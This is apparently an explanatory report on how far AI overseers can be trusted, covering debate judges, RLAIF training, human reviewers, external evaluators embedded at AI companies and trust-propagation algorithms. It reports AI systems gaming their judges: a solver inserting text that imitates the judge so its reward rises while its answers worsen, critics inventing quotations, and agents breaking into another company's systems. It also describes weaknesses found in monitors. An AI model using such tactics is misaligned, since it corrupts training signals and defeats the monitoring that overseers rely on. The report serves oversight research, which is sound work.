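A judge that is willing to check claims can still check the wrong ones. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, an experiment from April 2026, an honest model and a dishonest one debated 106 questions about invented worlds. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of these worlds, but the judge could ask another model whether the text supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

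| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The smaller judge often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more. The larger judge's new mistakes more often began when it checked a roughly true claim by the honest debater and the model answering the check wrongly called the claim false. These wrong answers are partly a flaw in the experiment, though real fact-checkers make such mistakes too. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no errors in 39 debates.

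When a judge can check only a few claims, it has to recognise which ones would settle the question. Elasky and colleagues' judges faced less of this difficulty because they could see the whole problem and test any step of the solution.

### People and models as judges

People may get more from a debate than weaker models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, so the researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

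Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; their accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. When the researchers did not tell AI judges what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The human judges had more room to improve because they started below 50%. Even after the debate, they were less accurate than these three AI judges had been before it. The experiment shows that debate can correct people's mistakes, but not that people are better judges than AI models.

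Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give some AI judges a false belief. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. This may show obedience more than stubbornness, because the model could have been keeping to its assigned role.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged a debate together, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time after discussion, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19% and 26%, though with three judges this reversal could be due to chance. Discussion did not help human judges, but combining their separate votes worked well. Weighted by confidence, the combined vote was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

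### Training against a judge

In all these experiments, the debaters had not practised against the judge. A model that learns from a judge's verdicts gets thousands of chances to find out what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward.

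They trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts against the solution.

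Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. To see how reliability can fall while rewards rise, suppose the judge reads 100 solutions at two points in training, and 70 are right each time.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
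|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 70) | 60 | 67 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | 6 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Someone who watched only the reward would think that training was going well.

Without a critic, the real judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

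With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a company cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it doesn't know when to stop training.

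The judge's weights were the same at the end of training as at the start, but a trust rating made at the start would still have gone out of date because the solver had changed.

### Why a weaker judge gained more from an extra round

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They expected it to depend more on what the debaters said, and therefore to gain more from an extra round.

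The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when the solver could answer the critic, for less time when the solver could not answer, and for the least time when there was no critic. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critic. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal because it already stayed reliable without one.

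The transcripts suggest a more specific reason. When the weakened judge heard only a critic, the critic learned to bluff. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, which easily fooled the judge. After a rebuttal, the judge seemed to focus on the mathematics again, even though the solver had also learned to use capital letters and accusations. This may explain why rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where the critics had not trained against the judge and so rebuttals had less bluffing to expose.

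Debate doesn't stop models from exploiting the judge unless something restrains the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report from another team, describes a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution at first and denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still kept rising, apparently because giving the best solution it could remained its best chance of a reward. The team has published plots from only one random seed, but they suggest that a judge can become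 less reliable at recognizing correct solutions and still be useful for training the solver.

Another remedy is to train the judge on evidence chosen to persuade it. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a toy experiment from August 2026, a judge had to classify an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares, which stronger agents chose. With a judge trained on random squares, consultancy got worse as the consultant became better at choosing, while debate held steady. When the researchers trained judges on squares that agents had chosen to persuade them, debate and consultancy did about equally well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from compensating for a judge that has not been trained on persuasive evidence.

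Mathematics problems have answers that researchers can check. In a blog post with the same title as the Google DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what people want from AI is harder to define, such as code that passes its tests and is also easy to maintain. The paper warns that on such tasks, judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

### Rhetoric and human judges

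*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment at Brown University that tested people on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story, but not the story itself, and decided which of two suspects was guilty.

The 68 debates were based on four stories. Four debates were plain. In the other 64, one side used one of four techniques: building its whole case around the facts it had stated first, using fallacious reasoning, using professional jargon, or writing at greater length. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

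The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In the fitted model, people chose side A 69.3% of the time when A used a technique and 52.0% when B did. The average effect is about half that difference. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

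Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A company can cancel out this effect on average by showing half its judges the debate in the opposite order. The effect of rhetoric is harder to cancel out because the company first has to recognise the rhetoric.

Neither confidence nor self-reported expertise predicted accuracy. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience judging or taking part in debates did not help, and neither did knowing about the technique in question. People who were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were not.

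Confidence predicted accuracy better in other studies. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right in 61% of all their verdicts after a debate, and in 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Khan and colleagues found their human judges well calibrated, but they had trained 30 people and kept the best 21. People in the Brown experiment were right only about 52% of the time overall, so they had little skill for their confidence to reflect. A company should test whether confidence predicts accuracy on its own cases before giving confident judges more weight.

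Spotting the rhetoric did not make people more accurate either. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using a technique. These readers chose that side less often than other readers did (48% against 63%), but were right about equally often (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the side using the technique was telling the truth half the time, so a judge that automatically marks down jargon will also reject some true claims.

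The effect of ordinary rhetoric is probably smaller than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side with the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This selection is partly realistic, because training also reinforces whatever works on the judge. The result also shows that rhetoric chosen for its effect on AI judges can work on people.

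### Does a trust profile need a fourth rating?

These studies separate four things that a single accuracy score for a judge would combine: its ability at the task, its readiness to verify claims, its resistance to rhetoric, and its stability while another model trains against it. Honesty explains none of these differences. For example, a judge that repeats a critic's false claim may sincerely believe it.

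Ability belongs under competence by domain, as long as solving a problem and judging an argument about it are rated as separate domains. Readiness to verify also affects statistical independence, because a judge that copies its critic repeats the critic's mistakes and adds no second opinion. Even the judges that did check scored within three points of their critic's macro-F1, so a good critic may have contributed most of what those judges got right.

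Resistance to rhetoric and stability under training could also count as competence, with "solutions by a model that has trained against this judge" as one more domain. Three dimensions would then be enough, and the company would only have to add harder cases to its tests.

The argument for a fourth dimension is that ordinary tests of competence contain nobody who is trying to sway the verdict. A rating for robustness would record how much accuracy a judge loses when somebody is. Suppose Judge N is right 90% of the time on neutral cases and 70% of the time when a model is trying to mislead it, while Judge P scores 85% and 80%. If a share *q* of cases involve such an attempt, the judges are equally accurate when

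90 − 20*q* = 85 − 5*q*,

which gives *q* = 1/3. Below that, Judge N is the better choice, and above it, Judge P is.

A company that uses a judge to sort routine answers may be well below one third, and it could pick the right judge with a neutral test. When the judge supplies a training signal, the model has a reason to sway the verdict on every case, so the company needs to know how accurate the judge is under pressure, whether it records this as a fourth dimension or as one more domain. It also needs to measure this accuracy in the format it will use, because the same judge may stay accurate with a critic and a rebuttal but not without them.

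## What should be asked of human overseers and outside evaluators?

Honesty, competence and independence may not be enough for the people and organisations at the top of an oversight chain. A debate judge only has to pick a side, but a person who oversees an AI system also has to act on what they notice, and an outside evaluator has to tell the public what it finds.

### Four conditions for a human overseer

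Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that human oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the system and the situation to see when to step in.
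- **Self-control.** They can carry out what they have decided to do, which a person who is exhausted or distracted may fail to do.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to do what the role requires.

Sterz and colleagues argue that effective human overseers need enough power to influence the system and its effects, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. They treat the first three as the conditions for holding someone morally responsible for the outcome. All four are necessary, so more of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

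Only some of what is asked of reviewers fits in a trust profile. Fitting intentions include honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest, since a reviewer who hopes to please the product team may not want to find problems. Epistemic access depends partly on the reviewer's competence in each domain, but also on what the company shows them. Even an expert lacks access if they see only a summary of a transcript.

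None of the three dimensions covers causal power, which depends more on the job than on the person. A reviewer with perfect judgement is useless if nobody will pause the system when they ask. Self-control affects how much of their competence a person uses, and it can change over an eight-hour shift. The four conditions leave out statistical independence because they describe one overseer at a time.

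### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets similar legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

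| Condition | Closest part of a trust profile | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | None | Overseers can override the output or stop the system, and have the authority to do so |
| Epistemic access | Competence by domain, in part | Overseers have training, can understand the system's limits and can interpret its output |
| Self-control | None | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine |
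| Fitting intentions | Honesty and independence of interest | Nothing specific |

The last row is a real gap. An employee whose bonus depends on how many applications the system processes could satisfy both articles.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring statistical independence in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks stop one person from copying the other, though two people with the same training may still make the same mistake.

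The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

### How well people check a model that is usually right

Warning people that a model makes mistakes may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with people who knew that the model they were checking was usually but not always right.

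In the first study, 192 people from an online panel answered difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 got 75% of them right. The participants gave a probability for each answer before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which the researchers hoped would keep people from seeking only support for the model's view. The researchers also tested whether paying people for better answers helped. They had predicted that people would end up more accurate than the model alone.

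Reading both sets of arguments made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall. An overall gain is hard to achieve when the model is usually right. If GPT-4 answers 100 questions and a reviewer overturns 8 of its 25 wrong answers and 8 of its 75 right ones, the final score is still 75, the same as if the reviewer had accepted everything. To beat that, the reviewer has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the rate has to be more than nineteen times as high.

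A single accuracy score would rate this reviewer the same as one who approves everything. But this reviewer catches a third of the errors, which could be well worth 8 needless rejections if errors do serious harm. A company can see the difference only if it records a reviewer's results separately for right and wrong answers.

In the second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. A company that requires reviewers to do research before signing off may therefore make them more confident in their approvals without improving their decisions.

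In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the model for more than one turn. The participants may simply have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

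Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no such loss on average.

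### Experience, rare events and lost practice

Skilled people also defer to AI. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
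| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right, so a test made up mostly of such cases would have rated all three experience groups about the same. Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Over-reliance lowers both competence and statistical independence, because a radiologist who copies the system's error is wrong in the same way as the system.

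People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If human reviewers of AI transcripts behave in the same way, a company that tests them on a batch in which half the transcripts contain attacks will overestimate the share they catch in ordinary work, where attacks are rare. This is a reason to mix test attacks into the transcripts they review each day, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes. Doing so might also keep reviewers alert.

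People can also lose a skill they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of the drop. Still, it is a reason to retest human overseers after a company gives them an AI assistant, with the assistant switched off.

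### Competence and independence in auditing

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The EU's AI Office held a workshop on how to define those qualifications and that independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report.

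Financial auditing has treated qualification and independence as separate requirements for decades. Under Rule 2-01, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on auditors, a qualified accountant must be registered and in good standing where they practise. They must also be independent, and they fail this requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they could not judge the client impartially.

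Competence and independence don't make up for each other. An excellent accountant on the audit team who owns a single share in the client is not independent, and a person with no ties to the client cannot sign the audit without a licence. Averaging scores for the two would hide such failures. An expert with a large shareholding who got 10 for competence and 2 for independence would average 6, the same as someone who got 6 for both.

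Auditors' ethical codes also distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Outsiders can check whether an auditor owns shares in the client or used to work for it, but they cannot observe the auditor's state of mind. The rules therefore ban certain relationships whether or not they sway the auditor.

Most of these bans concern independence of interest, but the ban on an audit firm keeping its client's books also guards against shared errors, because the firm would otherwise be checking its own work. AI models had a similar problem in experiments by Khullar and colleagues, where they rated their own insecure code more leniently.

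### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, much as a customer would use them. Evaluators learn little this way about how a company monitors the agents it uses in-house. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, describe two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

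In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators the kind of access employees have. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
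| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on the work |

Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic presents this as a way to be accountable for decisions based on information it cannot publish, some of which could help malicious actors or competitors.

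In the first large report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

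METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot weigh those interpretations, so they have to rely on METR's judgement and independence much more than they would with a fully published report. Redaction therefore makes an evaluator's trust profile more important.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce has published its terms in detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

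Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will ask whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen in everyday internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo Research considers it essential that OpenAI let it say publicly what it could not examine.

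In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers criticised OpenAI's programme as falling far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme did not meet the chief executive's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

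### Standards for evaluators

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that each does not have to bargain alone. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 states that the company it evaluated had no organisational or financial control over it, and discloses potential conflicts of interest. The checklist covers, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce plans to use it for the OpenAI pilot.

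The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, goes further. It calls for:

- evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree
- openness about methods, access and terms, with redaction only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
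- protection from retaliation, including secure funding for evaluators whose findings are unflattering
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The letter calls for expertise and independence, as auditing rules do, and adds conditions about power that resemble Sterz and colleagues' first condition. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI falls short of the letter's conditions on access and publication. It bars publishing any results on internal-only models. An evaluator that insisted on every condition might not have gotten a pilot.

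Charnock and colleagues propose more detailed terms. A company should grant any extra access that evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company may redact sensitive information, but the evaluator decides the report's conclusion and says whether any redaction matters to it. Unresolved problems would go to the board and, once the system has matured, to a government body if nothing else works. That last step would give evaluators some causal power, which a right to publish provides only indirectly.

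Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This stops attackers from reading about a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but it also means the public learns about some risks late.

### The case against the evaluators' independence

In two blog posts, Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these standards do not secure independence. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would accept the same structure if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

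The second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for gaps in AEF-1. His main complaints are these:

- **Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks only about simultaneous employment. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No". A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, without appearing in its checklist as a conflict. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
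- **Competitors.** AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
- **Donors.** An evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.
- **Future access.** An evaluator that hopes the company will invite it back has a reason to be gentle, and no checklist can remove that reason.

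Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also points to social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. The job talks are an even clearer case, because the American accountants' code of conduct requires an audit team member who is discussing a job with the client to report it and leave the audit until the talks end.

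The evaluators' published policies cover some of this. METR takes no funding from AI companies, and its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sets the test of whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This resembles the SEC's reasonable-investor test, except that METR applies it to itself. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Transluce also has an independence policy, and OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

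Disclosure has worked somewhat, since Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own account of its process. But disclosure only helps readers allow for a conflict of interest. It doesn't remove the conflict, and readers have no good way to tell how much to allow for it. The policies also deal mainly with individuals, whereas Bak-Coleman objects to the structure. He expects to hear that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, and replies that the public still has to find the whole arrangement credible.

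None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. METR's staff found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and METR has publicly disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed a warning threshold. Both are signs of independence of mind. The criticism mostly concerns independence in appearance, which matters more when redaction leaves readers with little else to judge by.

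### Access against distance

Evaluators' reliance on a company for future access is the hardest of the complaints to fix, because they need access to be competent. The team that investigated OpenAI's agents for six days was limited by what it could not see. A longer stay would have helped, but evaluators who spend months in a company's offices make friends there and come to depend on its goodwill.

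Long stays can also weaken statistical independence, because evaluators who learn how a system works from its developers may adopt the developers' assumptions about what could go wrong.

An evaluator with more access to a company may find more problems but be less free to report them. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 serious safety problems. Evaluator Q works inside the company and finds 80, but pressure and redaction keep 40% of those out of its report, so the public learns of 48. Evaluator R works from outside, finds 40 and reports them all. Q informs the public better as long as it publishes more than half of what it finds, assuming the problems it leaves out are no worse than the ones it reports. If the company's influence mainly keeps out the most embarrassing findings, R's 40 problems could be worth more to the public than Q's 48.

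Some other industries give inspectors more access and more independence. Charnock and colleagues point to banks, nuclear plants and meat producers, which all have inspectors on site. Those inspectors have legal authority, so a bank cannot respond to a harsh report by ending the visits. METR has no such protection, and Gyges stresses that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. US rules also limit how long an auditor can work closely with a client, requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years.

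An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator depends on a single company for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own. But neither a fund nor accreditation can make a company give evaluators access. Until a law does, an evaluator's rating for independence should record who can end its access, who pays it, and whom its staff used to work for.

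## What happens to trust as it passes along a chain?

The public cannot test an AI company's monitor. They may read an evaluator's report that the monitor works, and the evaluator may have relied on other AI models to reach that conclusion. At each step, somebody accepts a judgement about an overseer they have not examined.

### Doing a task and vouching for others

Cryptographers faced this problem when they needed to verify who owned a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message to Claire with her public key, but an impostor can publish a key under her name. Senders therefore rely on certificates, in which a third party confirms who owns a key. A sender who doesn't know that third party needs someone else to vouch for it, and so on.

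*An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* (Audun Jøsang, 1999) separates trust that a key belongs to its supposed owner from trust in someone's recommendations. A sender can be sure that a key is Bob's and still doubt whether Bob checked Claire's key before certifying it.

Overseers can also be trusted to check work (task trust) or to vouch for other overseers (recommender trust). An overseer can deserve task trust without deserving recommender trust, for reasons that involve all three dimensions of a trust profile. Recognising an attack in a transcript takes a different skill from estimating how many attacks another monitor misses. An overseer with no reason to lie about a transcript may have a reason to protect another overseer. And suppose a monitor recognises 95 of 100 attacks, and its answers are used to grade a second monitor. If the second monitor misses the same five,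 it will get full marks.

### One number for a whole network

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, uses one number for both kinds of trust. They designed EigenTrust in the early 2000s for file-sharing networks, where users, called peers, download files from each other and some share fake ones.

Each peer *i* counts its good downloads from peer *j* and subtracts the bad ones, treating a negative result as zero. It then divides by the total of its scores for all peers, so that its scores add up to 1. The result, c<sub>ij</sub>, is its trust in *j*. To judge a stranger, *k*, it asks the peers it has dealt with and weights their answers by its trust in them:

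t<sub>ik</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> × c<sub>jk</sub>.

Suppose peer *i* gives one acquaintance a score of 0.75 and another 0.25, and they give the stranger 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The stranger's score is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Peer *i* can then ask its acquaintances' acquaintances, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, one for each peer in the network. Each round also mixes in some trust in a few peers chosen in advance, such as the network's founders, which stops malicious peers from raising their scores just by rating each other highly.

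The number c<sub>ij</sub> is therefore both *j*'s rating as a source of files and the weight given to *j*'s opinion of others. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by assuming that peers who are honest about files will probably be honest in rating other peers.

In simulations, EigenTrust worked well against simple attacks. When 40% of peers were malicious and vouched for each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. (Good peers also supplied a fake by mistake 5% of the time.)

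EigenTrust did less well against what Kamvar and colleagues call malicious spies, peers that supply only good files and use their reputation to vouch for partners that supply only fakes. By providing 500 good files, the malicious peers got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when each of them mixed good files with fakes. EigenTrust still beat choosing at random, but it could never expose the spies, because their own files were always good. A separate record of how their recommendations turned out would have done so. A company needs the same kind of record to catch a monitor that judges transcripts perfectly but recommends bad monitors.

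EigenTrust's scores also don't show how much evidence they are based on. A peer that has cheated *i* and a peer that *i* has never met can both get zero.

### Opinions that include uncertainty

Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* sets out in full subjective logic, which separates ignorance from distrust. An opinion about a statement consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the statement is true (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*). These numbers can be calculated from a count of good and bad results. If *N* is the total number of results plus 2, belief is the number of good results divided by *N*, disbelief is the number of bad results divided by *N*, and uncertainty is 2/*N*. With no results, the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

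Suppose a company has followed up 18 of an evaluator's recommendations and found 16 sound and 2 bad. Its opinion of the evaluator as a recommender is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The evaluator has seen a monitor get 7 cases right and 1 wrong, so its opinion of the monitor is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The company has never tested the monitor. Jøsang's discounting rule gives the opinion it should form from the evaluator's advice:

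- belief = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

The company accepts the evaluator's belief and disbelief in the monitor in proportion to its own belief in the evaluator. The rest becomes uncertainty, including the company's disbelief in the evaluator, because bad advice about a monitor does not show that the monitor is bad. The resulting opinion carries as much evidence as about three and a half results, although the evaluator saw eight.

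Each additional recommender increases uncertainty unless the company trusts that recommender completely. The table shows how the same opinion of the monitor changes if each recommender in the chain is rated (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| Recommenders | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
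| 4 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Jøsang also converts an opinion into a single probability by adding a share of the uncertainty to the belief. If the company would consider good and bad results equally likely before seeing any evidence, that share is half, and the monitor with one recommender gets 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74. If the company had tested another monitor itself and found 73 results right and 25 wrong, its opinion of that monitor would be (0.73, 0.25, 0.02), which also gives 0.74. More testing could greatly change the company's view of the recommended monitor but would hardly change its view of the tested one, so the company can't decide which monitor to test from the single number alone.

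### Ignorant recommenders and lying ones

Jøsang's opinion about a recommender is limited because it combines competence and honesty in a single statement, that the recommender "is knowledgeable and will tell the truth". *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, by Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, shows that the right way to discount advice depends on which of the two is missing.

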